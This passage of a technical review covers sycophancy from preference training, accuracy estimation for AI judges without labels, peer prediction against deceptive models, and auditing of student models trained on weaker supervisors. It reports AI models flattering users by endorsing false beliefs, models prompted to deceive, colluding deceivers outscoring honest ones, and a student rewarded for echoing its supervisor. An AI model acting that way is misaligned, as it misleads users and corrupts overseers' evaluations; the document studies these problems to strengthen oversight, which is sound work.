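Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization should increase agreement with a false belief. Suppose a share p of the starting model's replies to some prompt endorse the user's false belief. If the optimization is gentle, with strength β, the share changes by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \beta\,p(1-p)\,\bigl(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\bigr),$$

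where the last two terms are the average rewards for replies that endorse the belief and for replies that don't. Agreement grows only if the reward model scores it higher on average. The starting model also matters. With β at 0.2 and a reward gap of 0.5, a model that agrees 30% of the time moves up by about 2 points, while one that agrees 1% of the time moves by only a tenth of a point.

When optimization is strong, average reward can be misleading because a few replies with very high rewards can outweigh all the rest. Training weights each reply by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β is the strength of optimization. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies get 0 and the tenth gets 5. Agreeing replies average 0.5, and with β at 0.1 they become rarer. With β at 1, a correction has a weight of 2.7 and agreeing replies have an average weight of 15.7, so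 agreement becomes more common. A reward model that usually gives corrections the higher reward can therefore still train a model to agree, if it gives very high rewards to a few polished falsehoods.

In experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found reward gaps in favor of agreement on a fair number of prompts, and behavior drifted in every configuration they tried. Because they injected bias using several methods, their results are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than of how often developers trigger it by accident.

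### Before, during or after preference training?

Two other studies from 2026 give approval a smaller role, and they look for the rest in different places.

Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of three open models came up earlier, tested each model after every stage of training. After pretraining on large amounts of text comes *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model imitates example responses. Then comes preference training, which makes it favor the better-rated response in each pair. The scores below are from just before and just after preference training:

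| Share of sycophantic responses | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned under pressure | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Opinions mirrored | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Social sycophancy | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, three of them in OLMo 3, and the nine changes average close to zero. Two of the three models improved in the only row that involves correct answers. Most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning, which also exposed the models to 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did.

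This is good evidence that preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models already trained on preferences, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. All three models also learned directly from pairs of responses, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning used in standard RLHF.

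Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the ratings themselves. For each pair of responses, another model graded how far each one agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in points:

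| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowdworkers | Users of the website | Annotators in five countries |
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The first column shows the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues had analyzed. The two results are consistent because agreement can be one of the best predictors of approval and still have only a small effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That conclusion fits the crowdworkers' data better than the Chatbot Arena data, where users rewarded agreement more on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. The datasets contain different conversations, so differences between the raters can't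 explain the whole gap.

They also tested whether training can increase agreement without human raters. Developers increasingly have a model score responses using a written rubric. Claude wrote rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, and some rewarded agreement even though nobody had asked for that. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that avoided correcting users, even when they had the facts wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rubrics that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that emphasized its opposite. The researchers had picked the 20 values in this test because they seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Another 20 values, chosen at random, produced both increases and decreases.

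A larger increase came without training, from placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

The findings conflict most clearly between Yang and colleagues, who saw no consistent increase in sycophancy during preference training, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, whose models drifted toward sycophancy every time. Both results fit the formula, because sycophancy should rise only where the rewards favor it. But Yang and colleagues also found that, judging by the models' internal activity, the preferred responses in their training data looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones for all three models. On that evidence alone, sycophancy should have increased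 in more than four of the nine cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no models on the human ratings they examined, so their study doesn't show whether the slant they found would have changed a model's behavior.

Researchers also disagree about what to fix. Yang and colleagues would start with the pretraining and fine-tuning data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would balance the preference data, check the rubrics and control when a model sees a user's profile. A model could need all of these remedies.

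### Users are not annotators

Most of these experiments used *annotators*, people researchers recruit to judge responses. Annotators usually work from instructions, often on conversations that aren't their own, and a developer can check their judgments against trusted labels. Users rate replies to their own questions when they choose to. An annotator who approves a false answer has probably missed the error, but a user may approve it because it confirms what they already believed.

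The GPT-4o update of April 2025, described earlier, is the best-documented production case. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A later, fuller account describes a less direct cause. GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. One of them, which OpenAI calls its primary reward signal, had been limiting sycophancy. The company believes that the update's changes, including a new signal from users' clicks, together weakened that signal.

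Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. This makes the failure hard to catch, because adding a useful signal can do harm by reducing the weight of another. User ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

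Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which reduced much of the problem. It has since promised to block releases over behavioral problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests look good.

Chandna and colleagues also distinguish users from annotators. They accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled people in a real product, and doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows the same for ordinary annotators. OpenAI's account only partly supports the first point. It shows that approval was a poor guide to the model's behavior, but it doesn't include accuracy figures from before and after the update, so we don't know how much less accurate the model became.

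## Can agreement among several judges show who is wrong when there is no answer key?

If we have only a student's answers and labels from a supervisor, which is again another model, we can count how often the two agree, but we can't tell which is right when they differ. Adding a third set of answers gives us three judges. If they make their mistakes independently, we can work out how accurate each one is from how often they agree with one another, even if nobody knows a single correct answer. A judge can be a person or a model, as long as it answers the same questions as the others.

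The idea comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to know how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling patients' records when the true responses are unavailable.

### Three judges

The simplest case has yes/no questions and judges who are equally likely to err whether the right answer is yes or no. If two judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, their agreement is the chance overlap from the error consistency formula:

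$$a_{12} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This becomes much simpler if we measure everything from the level of guessing. Let b = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a perfect one, and let m = 2a − 1. Then

$$m_{12} = b_1b_2,\qquad m_{13}=b_1b_3,\qquad m_{23}=b_2b_3.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first judge:

$$b_1^2=\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}.$$

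Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so b<sub>1</sub>² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64. Then b<sub>1</sub> is 0.8, and the first judge's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the second judge and 70% for the third.

The square root could also be −0.8. Three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often, because reversing every answer leaves the agreements unchanged. We therefore have to assume that at least most of the judges do better than chance.

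The accuracies also help settle individual questions. If the 90% judge answers yes and the other two answer no, a majority vote gives no, but the evidence is almost balanced. The first judge's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes, and the other two answers together give odds of about 9.3 to 1 for no.

### Allowing for different kinds of mistakes

Real judges may be better at recognizing one answer than the other, and there may be more than two answers. The method of Dawid and Skene handles both by estimating the answers and the error rates together. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, describe a version that works roughly as follows:

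1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key and calculate how often each judge gives each wrong answer.
3. Use those error rates to make a better key, in which reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

This is an example of *expectation maximization*, or EM. It can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid the repeated guessing. For yes/no questions, they calculate the covariance of every pair of judges, a measure of how much their answers vary together. If errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, the covariance of judges i and j is

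$$R_{ij} = (1-d^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

where d is the share of questions whose answer is yes minus the share whose answer is no, and π is a judge's average accuracy over the two kinds of question. With equal numbers of each kind and symmetric errors, this reduces to b<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>. Mathematicians call a table built from such products *rank one*, and standard *spectral* methods can recover the factors. To find d, Jaffe and colleagues do the same with triples of judges, whose covariances form a three-dimensional table, or *tensor*. The error of their estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions halve it.

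Jung and Lease tested blind evaluation on ten systems from a 2011 competition, which had classified 16,758 examples. The estimated scores correlated strongly with scores based on expert judgments for three of the four measures. EM beat majority voting, but a much cruder method usually did as well. It picks one system's answer at random for each example, uses those answers as the key, and averages the scores over 1,000 such keys.

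### What copying does to the estimates

All these methods assume that the judges' errors are independent, and a student trained on its supervisor's labels is an obvious exception. The supervisor in the running example is right on 70% of questions and the student on 78.5%, and they agree on 84.5%. Add an independent judge who is right on 80%. This judge agrees with the supervisor on 62% of questions and with the student on 67.1%. The three-judge formula gives:

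| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 85% |
| Student | 78.5% | 99.6% |
| Independent judge | 80% | 67% |

The formula's accuracy estimate is lowest for the independent judge, which is actually the best one, and almost perfect for the student. If their errors were independent, the student and supervisor would agree on only 61.4% of questions. The formula can fit their extra agreement only with high accuracy estimates for both. It then needs a low estimate for the independent judge, who often disagrees with them.

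A better third judge wouldn't fix this. Copying roughly tripled m for the student and supervisor, from 0.228 to 0.69. That multiplies their estimated b values by the square root of 0.69 / 0.228, or about 1.74, and divides the third judge's by the same amount, however good that judge is. A judge who knew every answer would get an estimated accuracy of 79%, lower than the estimates for both the student and the supervisor.

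An answer key based on these estimates would use the student's answer in every dispute, even when both of the others disagreed with it. The key would therefore be as accurate as the student, at 78.5%, while using the independent judge's answers would give 80%.

The formula's result is visibly wrong only when the dependence is a little stronger. If the student and supervisor had agreed on 853 of 1,000 questions instead of 845, with the same accuracies, the student's estimated accuracy would have been above 100%.

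Models needn't copy one another for this to matter, since they often share mistakes anyway. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on each item. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

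$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but these nine reached 72.0%. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse, at 70.7%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene ranged from 0.1 points worse than majority voting to 0.8 points better.

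Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that an answer was right. The nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the models had made errors independently, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are debatable. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

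### Keeping the student and supervisor apart

If we know that the student learned from the supervisor, we can avoid putting them in the same trio. Suppose we find a second outside judge who is right on 75% of questions and whose errors are also independent of everyone else's. The two outside judges agree on 65% of questions. We apply the formula once to the supervisor and the two outside judges, and once to the student and the same two judges. This gives the correct accuracies, 70% for the supervisor and 78.5% for the student.

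We can also work out how much the student copied without an answer key. From the first section, a − s = (1 − w)(r − c), and r + c = 1 on yes/no questions. With a = 0.845, s = 0.785 and w = 0.7, the repeat rate r is 60%.

One independent outside judge would be enough to show that the student is better than its supervisor. The student's m with that judge is 0.342 and the supervisor's is 0.24, so the student's b is about 1.4 times the supervisor's (0.342 / 0.24). The ratio would be the same for any independent judge that is more accurate than chance.

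Everything here depends on the outside judges being independent. With four judges we can partly check this, because independence would make m for the student and supervisor, multiplied by m for the outside judges, equal to the product for any other way of pairing off the four. Here the first product is 0.207 and the others are 0.068, so at least one pair must be making related mistakes. But there are two explanations:

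| Accuracy | The student and supervisor share mistakes | The outside judges share mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 85% |
| Student | 78.5% | 99.6% |
| First outside judge | 80% | 67% |
| Second outside judge | 75% | 64% |

Both columns fit every agreement rate exactly. If yes and no are equally common and errors are symmetric, both also predict the same frequency for every combination of four answers, so asking more questions wouldn't distinguish them. Knowing how the student was trained makes the first column far more plausible, but it can't establish that the outside judges are independent. Two language models with similar training data may well not be.

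### Choosing the least dependent explanation

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, try to do without strict independence. They write e<sub>i</sub> for a judge's error rate and e<sub>ij</sub> for the share of questions on which two judges are both wrong. For yes/no questions,

$$a_{ij}=1-e_i-e_j+2e_{ij}.$$

This *agreement equation* holds however correlated the judges' errors are, and every larger group of judges has a similar one. But there are always more unknowns than equations. Three judges have four agreement rates and seven unknown error rates, counting the rates at which two or all three err together. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose the solution in which the errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

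Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth on two real datasets. In one, the judges were classifiers that sorted noun phrases into categories such as cities or foods. The classifiers used different evidence, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes. For example, one might check whether a name ended in "burgh", and another whether it followed the words "mayor of".

The method would fail completely for a student and its supervisor, because their errors are dependent. In the trio from the running example, the false accuracies of 85%, 99.6% and 67% fit the agreements without any dependence, so the method would select them over the true ones. Platanios and colleagues note that users can minimize a different quantity if they know something about the judges. The obvious change here is to stop penalizing dependence between the student and supervisor, but that leaves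 a trio with too few equations to determine the accuracies.

### Algebraic evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, accepts the general agreement equations but rejects the solution that Platanios and colleagues give for three independent judges. That solution replaces e<sub>ij</sub> with e<sub>i</sub>e<sub>j</sub>, which Corrada-Emmanuel calls an "impossible factorization". The replacement fails when judges find one answer harder than the other. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of the questions whose answer is yes and 30% of those whose answer is no, with equal numbers of each. Their average error rate is 20%, so the product is 4%, but any two of them are both wrong on 5% of questions. The formula would put their accuracy at 81.6% instead of 80%. This error is small compared with the effect of copying. The derivation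 at the start of this section avoids it by assuming symmetric errors.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *algebraic evaluation* gives each judge two accuracies, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for those whose correct answer is no. Three judges can answer a question in eight ways, and the method counts how often each occurs. If the judges' errors are independent, these counts leave exactly two possible sets of accuracies, one of which is correct. As before, choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as roughly how common each correct answer is.

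The main attraction is that the equations sometimes have no sensible solution, which shows that the errors were not independent. The estimates may fall outside the range 0 to 1 or involve the square root of a negative number. A subtler sign is an estimate containing a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction. Accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, such as 785/1,000, so such an estimate can't be exactly right.

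This last alarm would sound for the copying trio, but also for almost any other judges. In the first example, the 90% and 80% judges agreed on 740 of 1,000 questions. If they had happened to agree on 742, the first judge's estimated accuracy would have been 90.2%, very close to the true 90%, but it would still have contained such a square root. Corrada-Emmanuel considers this sign more interesting in theory than in practice. The other alarms miss many cases of dependence, including the copying trio, whose estimates all look possible.

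A later experiment shows what the method can do when its assumption nearly holds. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, trained small neural networks to predict from census records whether people had jobs. To keep their errors apart, each network learned from different records and different facts about people, chosen after trying about 100 ways of dividing up the facts. The remaining correlation was about 0.02. The table gives results for three networks on 20,000 records, with the two labels called A and B:

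| | Majority vote | Algebraic evaluation | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that are A | 3,583 | 1,776 | 2,000 |
| Records that are A where only the first network answered B (1,813 records) | 1,813 | 416 | 415 |

Following the majority would mislabel 3,003 records. Algebraic evaluation shows that A is likely only when all three networks choose it, and following that rule would mislabel 1,720. Part of this gain comes from discovering that A is rare, since labeling every record B would mislabel 2,000. The experiment also shows that making judges independent can take a lot of work, and a student trained on its supervisor's labels starts out dependent on its supervisor.

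### What disagreement proves by itself

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. The student and supervisor disagree on 155 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 155 errors between them. At least one of them therefore makes 78 or more errors and is at most 92.2% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build an alarm in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. A user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible answer key. If no key would let all the judges meet the minimum, at least one of them must fall short.

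The principle is sound, but the paper's worked example is wrong. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot replies and judged each time whether A was better, B was better or the two tied. The paper concludes that no answer key would let both graders be right on more than half of each kind of item. But if one grader's own answers are the key, that grader scores 100%, and the other is right on 3 of 4 As, 10 of 18 Bs and all 3 ties, so the test should not have raised an alarm.

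Even when applied correctly, the alarm can't identify which judge is wrong, and it never goes off when the judges agree on a wrong answer. It therefore becomes less sensitive when a student copies its supervisor. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would never disagree with it, even though both would be wrong on 30% of questions.

Related questions can provide further evidence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), a later paper with the same main title, adds logical rules, such as that something can belong to only one of several categories. These rules can reveal some mistakes that all the judges share, as can the check by Gorbett and colleagues that gives models a claim and its opposite.

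### Paying for answers that predict other answers

*Peer prediction* uses agreement as an incentive. Researchers developed it to get honest answers from people whose answers nobody can check. The basic idea is that an honest, informative answer should help predict what other informed people will answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this to language models. Each round has three roles. The *source* is the model being scored, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model, possibly a much weaker one. The expert estimates the probability of the target's answer twice, before and after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

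$$\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log \Pr(\text{target's answer}).$$

With logarithms to base 2, a source whose answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 1, and a source whose answer lowers it to 0.1 scores −1. Each participant is paired with every other, once as source and once as target. The expert never has to decide which answer is correct, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

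Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs about how likely different combinations of answers are, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect a higher score by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. They also prove that this remains approximately true when starting beliefs differ, provided there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

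#### The experiments

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and kept the correct answers only for checking results. In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to favor answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

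A second set of tests compared participants told to answer honestly with copies of the same model told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, in some cases beyond 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer and so relies more on the source, which makes an honest source more helpful and a deceptive one more harmful. The same trend appeared when the deceptive participant was the question-answering model from the timed-judge experiment described earlier.

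However, the results varied a lot. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between scores and accuracy also depended on the subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting mistakes. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, and 0.24 with a 7-billion-parameter direct judge. The researchers point out that such correlations are always low when one of the two measures can only be right or wrong, which explains why the numbers are small but not why one is negative.

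The theorems cover a participant who lies alone, but not a group that lies together. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With a much smaller expert, honest models did better when two of the four participants were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

### Does a student collude with its supervisor?

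A student that has learned its supervisor's mistakes may believe them, whereas colluding participants normally coordinate on answers they don't believe. In the theory behind peer prediction, honesty means reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is correct. A student that sincerely repeats a copied mistake is therefore honest, and it has no incentive under the theorem to change its answer.

The effect on the scores is still much like collusion. Suppose the expert knows how often each pair of participants agrees and predicts accordingly. These are the average scores in the running example, added up over the other two participants, with and without copying:

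| | Accuracy | Score with copying | Score if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 70% | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Student | 78.5% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Independent judge | 80% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The scores rank the participants correctly when their errors are independent. But when the student copies the supervisor, the most accurate participant scores less than a third as much as either of the other two, because the student's and supervisor's answers predict each other so well.

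A more capable student might know both the right answer and what its supervisor would answer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each participant has only one private answer to report or disguise. In the same trio, this student would score 0.40 if it always gave the correct answer and 1.04 if it always gave the supervisor's answer. Training on these scores would teach it to become a human simulator, though here it would simulate a weaker model instead of a human.

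More participants could reverse this incentive. Each independent judge with 80% accuracy adds 0.28 to the correct answer's score but only 0.04 to the score of the supervisor's answer. With four such judges in total, the correct answer scores slightly higher, 1.23 against 1.17. The experiments by Qiu and colleagues didn't include a student trained on another participant's labels, so nobody has tested whether real models would respond this way. The judges would also have to be independent of the supervisor, because any judge trained on the supervisor's labels would raise the score for copying them.

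## What can unlabelled data never show, and how many trusted labels close the gap?

The methods in the previous section could estimate accuracy only because they assumed something about how the judges' errors were related, usually that they were independent. Without such an assumption, a supervisor model's labels and a student's outputs are compatible with any answer key.

When the student and supervisor disagree on a yes/no item, one of them is wrong, but their answers alone don't show which, because the same two answers are consistent with either being right. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, and there is no disagreement to suggest that the item needs checking.

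If we know only that the student agreed with its supervisor on 845 items in the running example and disagreed on 155, the student could be anywhere from 15.5 points less accurate than its supervisor to 15.5 points more accurate, and its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Having the supervisor label a million more items would tell us the agreement rate more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow either range.

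### Why more comparisons don't help

The same problem affects attempts to correct a biased judge. Many model judges prefer longer, more elaborate answers, and a common remedy is to estimate this preference from the judge's choices and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the choices contain no information about how much to subtract.

In the usual statistical model, an answer's appeal to the judge is its quality plus a bonus for elaboration, and the judge's choice between two answers depends on the difference in appeal. Suppose a terse answer has an appeal of 2 and an elaborate one has an appeal of 3. The elaborate answer could be better, with a quality of 3 and no bonus, or worse, with a quality of 1 and a bonus of 2. The model predicts the same choices either way. In 48 sets of real judges' comparisons, every size of bonus fitted the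 data equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

The correction still produces a number because the software assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated. When Xu and colleagues built a test in which this was true, the correction helped five biased judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. On two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse. According to the theory, this happens because the correction removes real quality when better answers also tend to be longer.

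Xu and colleagues offer two solutions, both of which add information about quality that the judge's choices don't contain. The first is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. The two versions have the same quality by construction, so any preference between them must be bias. The second is to use trusted labels to check whether the correction helps. With at least ten labels, this check never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although the sample can't rule out a true rate of wrong approvals of up to 6%.

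### A supervisor's value depends on its student

Trusted labels are expensive, so it helps to know exactly what information unlabelled data lacks. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Romano Li and Xunfan Cai work this out for a team that must decide which of several weak supervisors a student should learn from.

As in the earlier picture of a student projecting labels onto a floor, the answers are numbers, errors are squared, and the student copies only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. Take two supervisors:

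- The first is off by 1 unit in a direction the student can learn and 1 unit in a direction it can't, so its error is 1² + 1², or 2.
- The second is off by 2 units, all in the direction the student can't learn, so its error is 4.

If the student can represent the truth, it ends up with an error of 1 after learning from the first supervisor and 0 after learning from the second, even though the second supervisor is less accurate. Li and Cai show that weighting supervisors by their own errors can therefore be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured relative to the lowest error the student could reach.

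To choose well, the team would need to know how each supervisor's error divides between the two kinds of direction. Unlabeled data can't show this. Write f for the truth and e for a supervisor's error, so that its label is f + e. For any h,

$$f + e = (f+h) + (e-h).$$

A label of 7 could be a truth of 5 plus an error of 2, or a truth of 6 plus an error of 1. If we add h to the truth and subtract h from every supervisor's error, the labels stay the same. The students trained on those labels also stay the same, as does anything we could calculate from the labels and the students.

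#### Two worlds with the same data

In an example from Li and Cai, this changes what the team should do. Each item has three features, u, z and v, each set to +1 or −1 by its own fair coin toss. Supervisor 1 labels the item 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 labels it −2u + z − v. The student can use u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from supervisor 1 and −2u + z from supervisor 2.

In world A the truth is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. Because the tosses are independent, the average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients. In world A, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5u + z, an error of 2.25 + 1, or 3.25. Its student is off by 1.5u + z − v, which adds 1 and makes 4.25. The other entries follow in the same way:

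| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Gain from training on supervisor 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Best weight for supervisor 1 in a mixture of labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Unlimited unlabeled data would look the same in both worlds, so no method using only this data could guarantee a better than 50% chance of correctly saying whether training on supervisor 1 helps. The safest choice is to weight both supervisors equally, which gives the student an error of 2.25 in either world, compared with 2 for the best weights.

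The misfit between supervisor 1 and its student is 1 in both worlds, so it can't settle the question. If the team knew that the student could represent the truth, they could get the gain from the misfit, but they still couldn't find the best weights. For example, with truths of ½u and −½u, the gains are the same in both worlds and the best weights are still 5/8 and 3/8.

The exact results require squared error and a linear student that follows the same fixed training rule for every supervisor, such as a network with all but its last layer frozen. They don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. The step with h, however, holds for any training method, because the truth affects neither the labels nor anything trained only on them.

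#### Knowing how the supervisor learned

Sometimes we know how the supervisor was made as well as what labels it gives. Suppose it is a straight line fitted to true house prices by floor area. Its predictions then show how true prices vary with area, but not how they vary with garden size among houses of equal area.

What the team can conclude depends on *leakage*, Li and Cai's term for how far the students' outputs extend into this hidden part. If there is no leakage, the team can calculate, without trusted labels, how much each student improves on its supervisor. Choosing the best weights requires only that leakage be the same for all students.

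This requires an exact equation for the supervisor's training. In the weak-to-strong experiments, researchers did train the supervisor on correct answers, but nobody can write such an equation for a language model's training, let alone for a human's education. We also can't confirm from the labels alone that an assumed equation is right.

#### What sets the number of trusted labels?

When knowledge of the supervisors runs out, trusted labels have to supply the rest. The extra error from choosing imperfect weights is roughly

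$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

where n is the number of trusted labels, σ² is the variance of the noise in them, and d counts the differences between the candidate students that are still unresolved. It is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With five supervisors, σ² equal to 1 and 100 trusted labels, the extra error is therefore about 0.04 at most. The size of the student doesn't matter, because the team is only choosing among a few finished candidates.

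The number of labels needed to tell whether training helps at all depends on the size of the gain or loss. A gain or loss half as large requires four times as many labels. Checking several mixtures of supervisors takes more labels only if the mixtures raise different questions. In one simulation, about 100 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 copies of the same question, but when the questions were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 to 749 over the same range.

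Random sampling can also miss rare cases. If a supervisor's misconception affects only 1% of items, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 37% of the time.

### An audit of the running example

For yes/no items, the opening argument is a reason to sample disputed and agreed items separately. Suppose the 1,000 items in the running example represent a much larger pool with the same proportions, 15.5% disputed and 84.5% agreed.

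On disputed items, the student is right 120 times for every 35 times the supervisor is. If we label 100 of them, we should find the student right on about 77. Disputed items make up 15.5% of the pool, so the student's overall lead would be 15.5% × (0.774 − 0.226), or 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Labeling 100 items from the whole pool would give a standard error of 3.8 points, because about 85 of those labels would go to agreed items, where the two models are either both right or both wrong. We would need about 880 random labels to match the precision of the 100 disputed ones.

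But those 100 labels reveal none of the 180 shared errors, because finding those requires labels from the agreed items. A sample of 100 agreed items should contain about 21 shared errors, for an estimate of 21% with a standard error of about 4 points. The table shows what a team would know after each audit, with standard errors after the ± sign. The ranges leave out sampling error.

| | 100 disputed items | 100 agreed items | Both |
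|---|---|---|---|
| Student's lead over supervisor, in points | 8.5 ± 1.3 | −15.5 to 15.5 | 8.5 ± 1.3 |
| Student's accuracy | 12% to 96.5% | 66.5% to 82% | 78.5% ± 3.5 |
| Repeat rate | 0% to 88% | 54% to 100% | 60% ± 5 |

A team that saves effort by checking only the cases where the student and supervisor disagree could therefore know that the student is more accurate than the supervisor but have almost no idea how accurate either is.

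The best way to split the labels depends on the question. To compare the two models, all the labels should go to disputed items. To measure the student's accuracy alone, 200 random labels would do slightly better than the two samples of 100, with a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 3.5. None of these labels shows whether the student copied the errors it shares with the supervisor, so testing that still requires a ceiling student or a second supervisor.

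Shared errors are harder to measure when they are rare. If a sample of 100 agreed items contains none, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 mistakes in a pool of a million.

### Can the supervisor's labels reduce the cost?

The supervisor has already marked every item, so it seems wasteful to ignore its marks. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small trusted set to correct an estimate based on many cheap labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Applied to the student's accuracy, it works like this:

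1. Score the student on the whole pool with the supervisor's labels. In the running example, this gives 84.5%.
2. On the items with trusted labels, calculate how far the supervisor's marks overstate the student's accuracy. On average, this is 6 points.
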